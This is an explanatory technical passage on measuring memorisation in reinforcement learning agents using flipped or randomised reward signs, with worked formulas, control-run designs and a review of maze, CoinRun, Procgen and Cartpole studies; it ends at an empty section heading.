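- If rewards are 0 and 1 instead of −1 and +1, the expected reward is $p + (1-2p)r$. The extra p makes no difference when each attempt gets exactly one reward. If the agent gets a reward at every step, it makes longer episodes more attractive.
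- With more than two reward values, noise can change their order. Suppose a reward of 2 turns into 0 with probability 0.6. It is then worth 0.8 on average, less than a reliable reward of 1. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends Wang and colleagues' approach to continuous rewards, and its noise model includes cases like this, in which the best policy changes.

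A reward-flipping design can test memory only if each question keeps the same flip every time it appears. Researchers often call noise "random" without making clear whether it stays fixed in this way. Even "flipped per question" is ambiguous, because the program may make a new random choice each time the question appears.

### What the flip probability means

When the flip probability p is 0, nothing changes, and when it is 0.5, the original sign gives no information about the new one. At p = 1 there is no randomness, because every diamond is bad and every bomb is good. The agent only has to learn this one inverted rule, which also works on any new level with inverted signs. At p = 0.8 the inverted rule has 20% exceptions, so the rewards are as hard to memorise as at p = 0.2. The flip probabilities tested therefore only need to run from 0 to 0.5.

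In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, an agent probably learned an inverted rule. In CartPole, an agent earns +1 for every step on which it keeps a pole upright, up to 200. At the heaviest noise in their results table, one agent averaged 11.8 when it trained on the noisy rewards and 195.2 when it trained on the corrected ones. If the noise reversed more than half the rewards, each extra step lowered the agent's total noisy reward on average, so dropping the pole quickly was the right response to those rewards.

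Some experiments, such as Zhang and colleagues' 2016 experiment on image networks, replace labels with random ones instead of flipping them. With two possible values, a uniformly random replacement matches the original half the time, so replacing with probability q is the same as flipping with probability p = q/2. Replacing every label is therefore equivalent to p = 0.5, and a study that reports "40% random" binary rewards may have reversed only 20% of them.

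### A worked example

A hypothetical test has 1,000 training levels, each with two diamonds and two bombs. The program flips the sign of each object's reward with probability p, and the rewards are not rescaled afterwards.

A rule-follower takes both diamonds and avoids both bombs. Each diamond is now worth $1-2p$ on average, so the rule-follower baseline is an expected reward of $2(1-2p)$ per level. A perfect memoriser takes every object that is now positive. On average, $2(1-p)$ diamonds stay positive and $2p$ bombs become positive, so its expected reward is 2 per level at every flip probability.

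Now suppose that an agent remembers a share m of the levels perfectly and follows the rule on the rest. Its expected score is

$$\text{score} = 2m + 2(1-2p)(1-m),$$

and solving for m gives

$$m = \frac{\text{score} - 2(1-2p)}{4p}.$$

To interpret a training score, we need to know the baseline, which is the score the rule alone would earn. At p = 0.2 the baseline is 1.2, so a score of 1.6 gives m = 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. At p = 0.5 the baseline is 0, and the same score gives m = 1.6/2 = 0.8. At p = 0.1 the baseline is 1.6, so the same score gives m = 0.

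The test also allows a count of what there is to store. An object whose sign flips with probability p carries

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. At p = 0.5 this is 1 bit, so the 4,000 objects carry 4,000 bits. At p = 0.2 it is about 0.72 bits, for a total of about 2,890. The total is smaller because the agent can assume that an object is normal and store only the exceptions.

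| Flip probability | Rule-follower | Perfect memoriser | Bits to store | Error in m if the score is off by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | m is undefined |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1,880 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2,890 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 3,530 | 0.08 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 3,880 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 4,000 | 0.05 |

The baselines in the table are averages over all possible tosses. With 1,000 levels, the actual baseline will be close to this average, but with ten levels at p = 0.5, the rule-follower's score typically differs from 0 by about 0.45 by chance. The experimenter should therefore use the record of flips to calculate both the baseline and the memoriser's score for the levels actually used. Then m is the agent's distance above the baseline divided by the memoriser's distance above it. This calculation also works when a design rescales the rewards after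 flipping, as the published maze protocol does.

The same reasoning applies to prompts with rewards of 0 and 1. A model that always gives the correct answer scores $1-p$ on average and a perfect memoriser scores 1, so $m = (\text{score} - (1-p))/p$. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave up to 90% of their training prompts wrong reference answers. A Llama model's training reward on mathematics was almost the same at every level of corruption. A model that solved the problems correctly would have scored lower as corruption increased, so they reasonably conclude that Llama was fitting the wrong answers.

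### Choosing the grid

The best flip probability depends on what the test is meant to measure. At p = 0.5 no rule predicts the rewards, so any score reliably above the baseline comes from memory. This makes it the best setting for measuring how much an agent can store. It also makes learning harder to start, because an unfamiliar object gives zero reward on average and the agent may learn to leave everything alone. At p = 0.1 or 0.2 following the rule still earns reward on average, and the test shows whether an agent that has a good rule also memorises the exceptions. But m becomes imprecise when p is small, as the last column of the table shows.

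The test should also vary the number of training levels, preferably in combination with p. The maze study crossed flip probabilities from 0 to 0.5 with training sets of 10 to 10,000 levels. Rahman and colleagues varied the number of prompts from 8 to 2,048 when the answers were correct, but mostly kept it at 2,048 when they varied the share of wrong answers. That makes it harder to say how much corruption a model could memorise with fewer prompts.

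As the number of levels grows, the number of bits stored is more informative than m. An agent that remembers 80% of 1,000 levels at p = 0.5 has stored about 3,200 bits. If it remembers half of 10,000 levels, its score is lower, but it has stored about 20,000 bits. The agent has reached its effective capacity only when adding levels no longer increases the number of bits stored.

Researchers have measured the capacity of language models in this way. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) trained small transformers on random datasets of 1,000 to 9,300 examples and found that the most each model stored was roughly 0.8 bits per parameter. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) found 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter with a similar method. At these rates, 4,000 bits would take up about 1,100 to 5,000 parameters.

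Those models were trained directly on the random data, whereas an agent has to touch each object to discover the sign of its reward, so it may store less per parameter. Even at 0.8 bits per parameter, a network with a million parameters could store the flips for 200,000 levels. If such an agent fails to memorise 1,000 levels, a problem in training is a more likely explanation than a lack of capacity.

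### Scoring on unflipped levels

The test levels should keep their original reward signs, so that the score directly shows whether the agent has learned the original rule. An agent can't predict the flips on a level it has never seen, so flipping the test levels would multiply its expected score by $1-2p$ and add noise. At $p = 0.5$, every agent would have an expected score of 0, whether or not it had learned the rule.

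Another useful check is to run the trained agent on the *training* levels with their original signs restored. The levels look the same to the agent, so it will act as if the flips were still there. In the worked example, a perfect memoriser would drop from 2 to $2(1-2p)$, while a rule-follower would rise from $2(1-2p)$ to 2. For any value of m, the scores with and without the flips should add up to $4(1-p)$, or 3.2 at p = 0.2. If they add up to 2.8, the agent is losing points for some other reason, such as running out of time, and the formula has underestimated m.

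### Control runs

An agent with plenty of memory can still score near the baseline in training if it explores poorly or if the training algorithm fails to use what the agent has discovered. Zhang and colleagues point out that optimisation tends to be harder in deep reinforcement learning than in supervised learning. A few extra runs can help to distinguish these problems from a lack of memory.

The simplest control uses the same levels, network, settings and number of steps, but no flips. If the agent earns 1.5 instead of 2, it has trouble with the game itself. Passing this control is necessary but doesn't show that the agent explores enough. An agent that touches a few bombs, learns that they are bad and never touches one again will still play perfectly on unflipped levels.

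The same habit can badly distort the flipped run. Suppose this agent remembers the sign of every diamond in all 1,000 levels. It takes only the diamonds that are still positive and earns $2(1-p)$. The formula then gives m = 0.5 at every flip probability, even though the agent remembers every sign. At p = 0.2 it scores 1.6, the same as an agent that remembers half the levels and follows the rule on the rest.

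Recording which objects each agent takes makes it possible to tell these two agents apart. The agent that remembers half the levels avoids about half of the bad diamonds and collects about half of the good bombs. The agent that is afraid of bombs avoids all the bad diamonds and collects none of the good bombs. Counting how often the agent touched each reversed object during training also helps to tell them apart. The equivalent for a language model is to check whether it ever writes the answer that a wrong key rewards, because a wrong label is reinforced only if the model writes that answer, as Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*

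Another control is a very small training set with the same flip probability. Ten levels at p = 0.5 contain only 40 bits, so an agent that can't learn them probably isn't failing for lack of memory. Agents in the maze study passed this check, with near-optimal training scores on ten levels at every flip probability. However, the agent also gets more practice on each level when there are fewer of them. In a million episodes, it visits each of ten levels 100,000 times, but each of 1,000 levels only 1,000 times. A second run on ten levels with 10,000 episodes gives 1,000 visits per level and shows whether that is enough.

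In a third control, the agent's input includes the current sign of every object. The agent no longer has to remember anything, but it still has to find its way around and collect bombs that have become good. If it does badly, the problem lies in the network or the training. Success is weaker evidence that poor memory explains a failure in the real test, because showing the signs also makes exploration easier. The agent can learn "take whatever has a plus" from a few levels and apply it to all of them, whereas without the signs it has to try each object for itself.

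Lastly, a run with fresh noise at the same p checks the test itself. The score should stay at or below the baseline, which is 1.2 at p = 0.2. A reliably higher score means the agent is getting information about the flips from something other than memory, for instance because a reversed object looks slightly different on the screen.

The experimenter needs to repeat all of these runs from several random starting points, because reinforcement learning results can vary widely from one start to another. The best run helps to judge whether the agent can memorise the flips, and the average helps to judge whether it usually does.

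### Reading the result

In the table below, a training score is high if it is clearly above the rule-follower baseline, and a test score is high if it is close to that of an agent trained without flips. The agent passes the controls if it scores near the maximum without flips, on the small training set and with the signs visible, and stays at or below the baseline with fresh noise. A failed control usually casts more doubt on a low training score than on a high one, because poor exploration can hide memorisation but can't produce it.

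| Training score | Test score | Controls | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Passed | The agent memorised flips and also learned a rule that works on new levels. |
| High | Low | Passed | The agent memorised flips but did not learn or keep the original rule. At p = 0.5 this is the expected result, because the training rewards gave no evidence for the rule. |
| Low | High | Passed | The agent followed the rule and memorised few flips within this training budget. It might memorise more with longer training or a higher p. |
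| Low | Low | Passed | The agent could not cope with this many flips within this budget. Limited effective capacity is a plausible reason, especially if the score falls steadily as levels are added. |
| High | High or low | Failed: fresh noise | Information about the flips is leaking to the agent, so the score is not evidence of memorisation. |
| High | High or low | Failed: any other control | The agent memorised flips, but m probably understates how many. |
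| Low | High | Failed | The agent learned the rule. It may never have discovered the flips, so the result says nothing about its memory. |
| Low | Low | Failed | Training failed, and the result says nothing about memory. |

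## Flipped reward signs in maze games

In April 2018, Zhang and colleagues extended the random-label experiment to reinforcement learning by flipping reward signs in their maze game. Three of the four researchers had also worked on the 2016 experiment with images. It was not obvious that agents would memorise as image classifiers had. Agents' networks tend to be smaller, and an agent passes through so many different states in every level that it might see too much data to store.

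### The game and the flips

The game has three versions. BASIC is an empty 9 × 9 room. BLOCKS is a 13 × 13 room with eight single-square obstacles in random places. TUNNEL is also 13 × 13, but its internal walls form long corridors, which make it the hardest to navigate.

Every maze contains five objects. A red diamond and a blue diamond give +1 each, and a bomb and a thunder symbol give −1 each. The fifth object is a key, which gives 0.1 and ends the episode. An agent that hasn't taken the key after 200 steps loses 1 point. Moving has no penalty, but walking into a wall gives −0.01. An agent earns the maximum total of 2.1 by collecting both diamonds and then the key.

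The agent sees the whole maze as a stack of grids that show the walls, its own position and the position of each object. The grids don't show whether an object's reward is positive or negative. The agent can move up, down, left or right, or stay where it is.

The training algorithm was A3C, an actor-critic method. The actor chooses the moves, and the critic predicts how much reward is still to come, which provides a baseline for measuring whether a move turned out better than expected. Four workers played separate copies of the game and sent updates to a shared set of network weights. A fifth worker regularly fetched the latest weights and played test levels with them but never sent updates back, so the experimenters could follow training and test scores side by side without the test levels influencing training.

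The training sets had 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels. In each training level, the program flipped the sign of each object's reward with a probability p between 0 and 0.5, using the level's number as the random seed. It then rescaled the level's rewards to keep the best possible score at 2.1. If all five rewards were negative, rescaling couldn't do this, so the program drew the flips again. The test levels kept their original signs.

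### How much the agents memorised

The table gives results for BASIC mazes with three kinds of network. A convolutional network (ConvNet) applies the same small filters at every position in the grid, while a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) has separate connections for each position. Each entry lists the training score and then the test score, both averaged over the three of 20 runs with the best training scores.

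| Levels | Flip probability | MLP | ConvNet | Larger ConvNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 2.1 / −0.6 | 2.1 / −0.1 | 2.1 / −0.3 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 2.1 / −0.2 | 2.1 / −0.3 | 2.1 / −0.3 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 2.1 / −0.4 | 2.1 / −0.6 | 2.1 / −0.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 2.1 / 0.9 | 2.1 / 1.2 | 2.1 / 1.4 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 2.1 / 0.4 | 2.1 / 0.9 | 2.0 / 1.1 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 2.0 / −0.4 | 2.1 / −0.6 | 2.1 / −0.4 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 2.1 / 1.6 | 2.1 / 2.0 | 2.1 / 2.0 |
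| 1,000 | 0.2 | 2.0 / 0.9 | 2.0 / 1.1 | 2.0 / 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 2.0 / −0.2 | 2.0 / −0.1 | 2.0 / 0.0 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 2.1 / 1.9 | 2.1 / 2.1 | 2.1 / 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 1.7 / 1.4 | 1.6 / 1.5 | 1.8 / 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 1.3 / −0.1 | 1.2 / −0.1 | 1.6 / 0.1 |

At p = 0.5, an agent that has memorised nothing can't average much above 0. If it always takes both diamonds and then the key, it averages about −0.3, because levels with few good objects have their rewards scaled up, so mistakes there lose more points. If it goes straight for the key, it averages just above 0. The agents trained on 1,000 levels scored 2.0, so they had memorised nearly all of the signs that mattered.

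Five signs in each of 10,000 levels come to about 50,000 bits. About 40,000 of these affect how the agent should play, because one sign in each level is the key's, and the agent has to finish with the key whatever its sign. A key that loses the agent a fraction of a point is still better than the 1-point penalty for running out of time.

If the score is proportional to the share of levels an agent memorised, a score of 1.2 out of 2.1 corresponds to about 57% of the levels, or 23,000 bits. The larger ConvNet's score of 1.6 corresponds to about 30,000 bits, and a score of 2.0 on 1,000 levels corresponds to 3,800 bits. These are rough estimates, since an agent may memorise only some of the objects in a level. But they suggest that the agents stored far more in total when they trained on 10,000 levels than on 1,000, although they memorised a smaller share of the levels.

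Zhang and colleagues take the lower scores on 10,000 levels as a sign that the networks were running out of capacity. Network size alone is unlikely to explain the lower scores, at least for the MLPs. Even the smallest MLP has more than 65,000 weights between its two hidden layers, not counting those connected to the grid, and the largest has over two million. An agent also gets only about a tenth as much practice on each level with 10,000 levels as with 1,000. A run ten times as long would show how much this matters.

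At p = 0.2, an agent that followed the original rule by taking both diamonds and the key in every level would earn about 1.1 on average. On 10,000 levels, the agents scored between 1.6 and 1.8 in training, and between 1.4 and 1.7 on new levels with the original signs. They had therefore learned the rule fairly well and also memorised many of its exceptions.

However, memorising the exceptions lowered the agents' test scores. With 1,000 training levels, the ConvNet's training score stayed between 2.0 and 2.1 at every flip probability in the results table, but its test score fell from 2.0 without flips to 1.1 at p = 0.2 and 0.3 at p = 0.4. The agents therefore fell well short of the ideal of memorising the exceptions and following the original rule everywhere else. They came closer with 10,000 levels, perhaps because more levels give more evidence for the rule or make the exceptions harder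 to store.

The test scores at p = 0.5 also differ with the number of training levels. An agent that collects all five objects in an ordinary maze scores 0.1, because the diamonds cancel out the bomb and the thunder. Agents trained on 10,000 random levels scored about that, between −0.1 and 0.1. Those trained on ten levels scored between −0.4 and −0.9, which suggests they often failed to finish a new maze. Training on many levels with random rewards probably taught agents to get around a maze, even though it couldn't teach them what to collect.

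On small training sets, the agents also came close to the maximum in BLOCKS and TUNNEL mazes at every flip probability. The drop on larger sets was greater in TUNNEL. Even there, agents with 10,000 heavily randomised levels scored clearly higher in training than an untrained agent, which would score below 0 because it tends to run out of time.

### Networks that memorise and networks that generalise

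Readers can use the table to check whether the networks that memorise best also generalise worst. The standard ConvNets and the MLPs seem to fit this pattern. On 10,000 levels with flips, the MLPs had slightly higher training scores. With 1,000 unflipped levels, both reached 2.1 in training, but on new levels the ConvNets scored 2.0 and the MLPs 1.6.

The larger ConvNets do not fit the pattern. At p = 0.5 on 10,000 levels, they scored 1.6 in training, compared with 1.3 for the MLPs, so they memorised more. They still generalised better on regular mazes, with test scores of 2.0 after training on 1,000 levels and 1.4 after training on 100, compared with 1.6 and 0.9 for the MLPs.

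Zhang and colleagues explain this by inductive bias, the preferences a learning method has before it sees any data. In the ordinary game, a diamond is good wherever it lies. A ConvNet detects the same patterns everywhere in the grid, so it can easily apply what it learns about a diamond in one corner to a diamond in another. An MLP has to learn much of this separately for each position. The ConvNet's advantage disappears when the signs are random, because the reward then depends on the level.

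The explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate it, because the networks also differ in depth and number of weights. The explanation also doesn't account for every result. At p = 0.4, with 10,000 training levels, the MLPs scored 0.8 on new levels, while the standard ConvNets scored 0.5 and the larger ones 0.6. The MLPs' 0.1-point advantage over the standard ConvNets in training is too small to mean much without a measure of the spread between runs. The difference between the MLPs and the larger ConvNets is more convincing, and is enough to show that one network can be better than another at both memorising and generalising.

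### Why added randomness misses memorisation

Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, proposed "sticky actions" to guard against memorised play in Atari games. At each step, the game has a 25% chance of repeating the agent's previous action instead of carrying out its new one, so a stored sequence of button presses soon stops matching the state of the game.

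Sticky actions reduced the average score of Brute, an algorithm that replays fixed sequences of moves, from 6,909 to 308 on the game Asterix and from 1,432 to 148 on Space Invaders. With sticky actions, the score of DQN, a neural-network agent that chooses its moves from the screen, fell from 3,501 to 3,123 on Asterix and rose from 673 to 687 on Space Invaders. *Dopamine* (2018), a framework for reinforcement learning research, turns sticky actions on by default.

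DQN's steady scores rule out a fixed sequence of moves, but not other kinds of memorisation. An agent can recognise a level and remember what to do in it, and it probably still recognises its situation after a repeated move.

Zhang and colleagues tried sticky actions and random starts in the mazes. Random starts put the agent on a random square but leave the rest of the level unchanged. Even agents trained with completely random rewards kept their high scores on BASIC training levels under either or both of these disturbances.

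Extreme stickiness made little difference when the game repeated the move the agent *chose* one step earlier. In one example, an agent trained on ten levels still collected everything it should when the chance of a repeat was 99%. At 99%, the agent is playing with a delay of one step, and the right move usually stays the same from one step to the next. In another version, the game repeats the move it last *carried out*, which at 99% leaves every agent standing almost still, whether it generalises or not. In both versions, the score curves for agents trained on 10 levels and on 10,000 were nearly identical as stickiness increased.

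Random starts did expose one kind of memorisation. The same agent played a TUNNEL training level almost perfectly from its usual starting square, but from a different square in that level it got stuck in a corner, kept walking into walls and ran out of time with a score below −1. It had memorised good moves for the places it usually passed through without learning to navigate.

Zhang and colleagues followed an agent trained on 1,000 levels with p = 0.5 through a training level in which the flips had made both diamonds bad and the bomb and the thunder good. Starting from an unfamiliar square, the agent avoided the diamonds and collected the bomb and the thunder. With sticky actions, a repeated move pushed it into a diamond and it lost a point, but it then collected the right objects.

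This agent must have memorised the signs, since nothing else indicated that these diamonds were bad. But it had stored which objects to collect rather than a route to them, and it had also learned to navigate. Moving its starting point doesn't change the walls or the objects' positions, so the agent can still recognise the level. Zhang and colleagues picked these examples by hand and treat them as illustrations, but the average scores show the same behaviour.

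Adding randomness during training, through either random starts or sticky actions, raised test scores on BASIC mazes slightly, but the agents still fitted random training levels almost perfectly. Using both together made large numbers of random levels harder to memorise in BLOCKS mazes but hardly changed the training scores in TUNNEL mazes.

### Weak points in the design

Reporting the best three of 20 runs is a suitable way to test whether agents *can* memorise flipped rewards, but it hides how often they do. The tables also don't show how much the runs varied. When some rewards are flipped, choosing runs by training score favours those that memorised more, which may lower the reported test scores at p = 0.2 and 0.4.

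Besides having different starting points, the 20 runs each used a network picked at random from a list, a random learning rate and a random strength for the term that encourages varied moves. The best three runs at p = 0 may therefore have used different networks from the best three at p = 0.5. In the 2016 image experiment, by contrast, the network and settings stayed the same when the labels changed. The names "ConvNet" and "larger ConvNet" are also imprecise. Both lists contain the same two small networks, one of which has fewer than 2,000 weights in its filters, while the largest network on the second list has over seven million.

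Rescaling makes scores easy to compare, but it also makes the size of rewards and penalties vary between levels. If the key and one other object are good, rescaling multiplies the level's rewards by about 1.9, so each mistake loses the agent about 1.9 points. If the key is the only good object, which happens in about one level in 31 at p = 0.5, the factor is 21. The training algorithm clipped rewards to between −2 and 2, so the agent never received a penalty of 21. Clipping preserves the sign of a reward, so it shouldn't prevent memorisation, but the agent trained on slightly different rewards from the ones the rescaling produced.

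The size of a rescaled reward can also reveal the signs of other rewards. If a diamond gives about +0.5, both diamonds, the bomb and the thunder must be good in that level. An agent that remembers rewards within an episode could use this without having stored anything about the level. The agents in this study saw only the current grids and had no memory of this kind, so the problem probably didn't affect them. Anyone who repeats the test with a network that has memory should leave out the rescaling, or at least check for this leak.

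All three mazes have the same objects and rules, and all the agents used the same training algorithm. The agent always sees the entire level, which makes levels easy to recognise. In a game with a partial view, an agent might have to explore before it knows which flips apply. The study also reports no control runs with fresh noise or with visible signs. Even so, a score of 2.0 on 1,000 levels with random rewards is hard to explain without memorisation. The lower scores on 10,000 levels are more ambiguous without those controls.

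### Held-out levels after 2018

Zhang and colleagues recommended separate training and test levels even for games that already contain randomness. Later in 2018, Cobbe and colleagues did this on a larger scale with CoinRun. They trained agents on sets of up to 16,000 levels and on an effectively unlimited supply, then measured the percentage of levels the agents solved.

| Training levels | Small network: training | Small network: new levels | Deeper network: training | Deeper network: new levels |
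|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 500 or more training levels, the deeper network did better on both those levels and new ones. Cobbe and colleagues also built a maze game in which the agent sees only the 9 × 9 squares around it. Agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of them and 68% of new ones. The gap closed only at around 128,000 mazes, whereas 1,000 levels were nearly enough to close it for a ConvNet in the BASIC mazes.

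Randomness was more useful in Cobbe and colleagues' experiments than in the maze study. They found that forcing the agent to make some random moves during training, or rewarding it for varied behaviour, improved its scores on new CoinRun levels more than any standard regularisation method they tried.

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the approach to Procgen, a collection of 16 games. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. In one experiment, the agents always played the same levels in the same order, much as in an ordinary video game. They became competent at the first several levels in most games, but tests with levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing general. The researchers called sticky actions a superficial remedy, because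 the agent still meets nearly identical situations repeatedly.

In many Procgen games, training scores rose once the training set passed a certain size. Adding levels gives an agent more to store, so pure memorisation can't explain the rise. Cobbe and colleagues attribute it to skills that carry over between training levels, with easier levels helping the agent to learn harder ones. A gap between training and test scores may come from memorised levels, or from a general rule that happens to work only on the training levels. Flipped rewards can distinguish these two causes, but the CoinRun and Procgen experiments kept their rewards unchanged.

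Held-out levels are now common in this kind of research. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, examined the code of twelve Procgen projects and found that eleven tested agents on new levels. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes beyond separate random seeds and recommends holding out whole scenarios, such as link failures or unusually busy days for an agent that manages a communications network.

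Keshari argues that researchers should also compare both scores with an agent that moves at random. In Heist, one of the Procgen games, agents trained on 200 levels scored 6.94 on those levels, compared with 3.54 for random play. On new levels, the trained agents scored 3.00, compared with 3.15 for random play. The agents had learned a good deal about their training levels, but this gave them no measurable advantage on new ones.

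The comparison also depends on how the agent picks its moves. Like the maze agents, Keshari's agents produce a probability for each move and normally sample from these probabilities. In the game Miner, they averaged 5.93 on new levels when they played this way, but only 0.60 when they always took the most probable move. Random play scored 1.17. A flipping test that changed the way moves were picked between the training and test levels could therefore show a gap unrelated to memorisation.

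Other researchers have looked for memorised levels inside the network. *DRED* (2024) uses a classifier to predict which training level an agent is in from the agent's internal features. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, estimated how much information these features contain about the level. When they gave the actor and the critic separate networks in Procgen, the actor's features contained 20% less of this information than a shared network's features, and the critic's contained 35% more. The critic has to predict all the reward that remains in a level, so information about which level it is in is more useful to the critic than to the actor.

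They also give an upper limit on the generalisation gap:

$$\text{gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\; I(Z;L)}$$

Here $|L|$ is the number of training levels, and $D$ is twice the largest possible magnitude of an expected return. $I(Z;L)$ is the information that the actor's features $Z$ contain about the level, which Garcin and colleagues describe as a measure of how easily one can infer the current level from them.

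Flipped rewards show that the formula can't be right if $I(Z;L)$ measures only information about which level the agent is in. The invented game from the previous section has 1,000 levels, four objects worth +1 or −1 each, and p = 0.5. A perfect memoriser averages 2 on its training levels and 0 on new levels with their own random flips, so the gap is 2. Returns lie between −4 and 4, so $D$ is 8. Identifying one of 1,000 levels takes at most ln 1,000, or about 6.9, natural units of information (each about 1.44 bits). The formula would then limit the gap to 0.94, which is less than the actual gap. For a limit of this kind to hold, the information term has to include everything the agent has stored about its training levels, which here means 4,000 reward signs as well as the ability to tell the levels apart.

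## Randomised rewards in control tasks, and rewards that do not matter

A task such as balancing a pole has only positions, angles and speeds on a continuous scale, with no objects whose rewards an experimenter could flip. In June 2018, two months after the maze study, a different team, Zhang and colleagues at McGill University and Facebook, published a test for such tasks that alters the reward by region of the state space.

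### Random multipliers by region

The program divides the range of one state variable, such as the angle of the pole, into three equal bins. With probability $p_{\text{rand}}$, a bin gets a multiplier drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, and the program multiplies every reward in that bin by it. A training seed fixes an episode's starting state. Each seed has its own multipliers, which stay the same throughout training, so a learner could memorise them.

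A multiplier usually does less damage than a sign flip. Half of all multipliers are positive and only shrink the reward. Since multipliers average 0, the expected reward in a bin is

$$(1-p_{\text{rand}})\,r + p_{\text{rand}} \times 0 = (1-p_{\text{rand}})\,r,$$

compared with $(1-2p)\,r$ for flips. The original reward therefore vanishes from the average at $p_{\text{rand}} = 1$, whereas with flips it vanishes at p = 0.5.

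With one seed, the learner has at most three multipliers to learn, and often none. At $p_{\text{rand}} = 0.1$, the chance that all three bins keep their ordinary reward is 0.9³, or 73%, so a good score on a single seed at that setting is weak evidence of how well the learner handles random rewards.

| Task | What the agent has to do | Binned variable | Training seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | Keep a pole upright on a moving cart | Angle of the pole | 1, 10, 100 |
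| Acrobot | Swing a two-link pendulum upwards | Angle of the first link | 1, 2, 5, 10 |
| Reacher | Move a two-link arm to a target | Angle of the first link | 1, 100 |
| Thrower | Throw a ball into a box | First number in the observation | 1, 100 |

In Cartpole, agents trained on one seed learned the random rewards, most visibly at $p_{\text{rand}}$ = 0.5 and 1. Agents trained on 100 seeds followed the original reward, and their performance collapsed only at $p_{\text{rand}} = 1$. In Thrower and Reacher, one seed was also easy to memorise and 100 were much harder.

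The Cartpole network probably had enough capacity to memorise the rewards of 100 seeds, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that it did not. A hundred seeds have only 300 multipliers, and the network had about 260,000 weights between two of its 512-unit hidden layers.

A better explanation is that the agent couldn't tell the seeds apart. It observes the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed, and after a few steps the same combination could have come from many different starts. It would then learn from the average over all seeds. At $p_{\text{rand}} = 0.5$, the average multiplier in each bin is about $0.5 \pm 0.06$, so staying upright is clearly rewarded. At $p_{\text{rand}} = 1$, the average is about $0 \pm 0.06$, so there is almost nothing to learn. This matches the results without assuming any limit on memory. The explanation is less convincing for Reacher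 and Thrower, where the target's position differs between seeds and the agent can observe it.

Agents trained on a single seed also generalise poorly with ordinary rewards. On 100 test seeds, Thrower agents averaged about −101 after training on one seed, −53 after five and −50 after 100. A poor test score after training on one seed with random rewards may therefore have little to do with the randomisation. More complicated tasks need more seeds. When the experimenters added four more boxes and told the agent which one to aim for, a gap between training and test scores remained even with 100 training seeds.

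### Random labels in a task with moves

The same study includes a task whose cases are easy to tell apart. The agent starts in the middle of a covered image of a handwritten digit, and each move uncovers a 5 × 5 pixel window. After every move, the agent names a digit. The episode ends with a reward of 1 when the answer matches the label, or with no reward after 100 steps. Here the experimenters randomised the labels but kept the reward rule, so the test is similar to the 2016 experiment on image networks.

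With 10,000 training images, agents could still fit the training set perfectly as the share of random labels rose, but their results on test images got worse. Fitting the training set required ResNet-18, a larger image network than the experimenters first used. Ten thousand random labels from ten classes contain about 33,000 bits of information, far more than 300 multipliers do. So agents can store a great deal while they act, at least when the network is large enough and each case is recognisable.

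Letting the agent keep guessing weakens the experiment, because 100 random guesses would hit the label with a probability of 99.997%. But an agent that relied on random guessing would do as well on test images as on training images, and these agents did worse on test images.

### The flaw in Cartpole

Zhang and colleagues themselves point out a more serious problem with Cartpole. The original reward is +1 for every step, so any reward that gives longer episodes a higher total also trains the agent to do the original task.

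Suppose the multipliers are −0.6 when the pole leans left, +0.3 when it is near upright and +0.8 when it leans right, and an episode lasts at most 200 steps.

- An agent that keeps the pole near upright throughout earns 200 × 0.3 = 60.
- An agent that lets the pole fall to the right, after five steps in the middle bin and five in the right one, earns 5 × 0.3 + 5 × 0.8 = 5.5.
- An agent that has learned the multipliers might keep the pole swaying between the middle and the right. With 100 steps in each bin, it earns 30 + 80 = 110.

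The first and third agents both score 200, the maximum, on the original reward. The random multipliers changed which way the pole should lean, but the best policy for them is still a best policy for the original task. Keeping the pole up earns negative reward in every position only if all three multipliers are negative, which happens for one seed in eight at $p_{\text{rand}} = 1$ and one in 64 at $p_{\text{rand}} = 0.5$.

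The experimenters scored their Cartpole agents on the original reward, so a high score can't show that an agent memorised its multipliers. Scoring the agents on the altered reward as well would have distinguished the 60 from the 110.

*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, isolates the same effect. One of its tasks has three states. The agent can move back and forth between two of them until time runs out, or enter the third, which ends the episode. Every step earns +1 in one version of the task and −1 in the other, so the sign alone determines whether the agent should stay. An algorithm with a built-in bias towards long episodes will do well on the first version whatever it has learned.

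This also happens in practice in some forms of imitation learning, where the agent gets a reward for behaving like an expert. According to *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018), a common formula for this reward works well in tasks that call for a survival bonus, while another formula, whose rewards are always negative, cannot provide one. Such built-in preferences can produce good results even without expert data.

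### Comparing scores across noise levels

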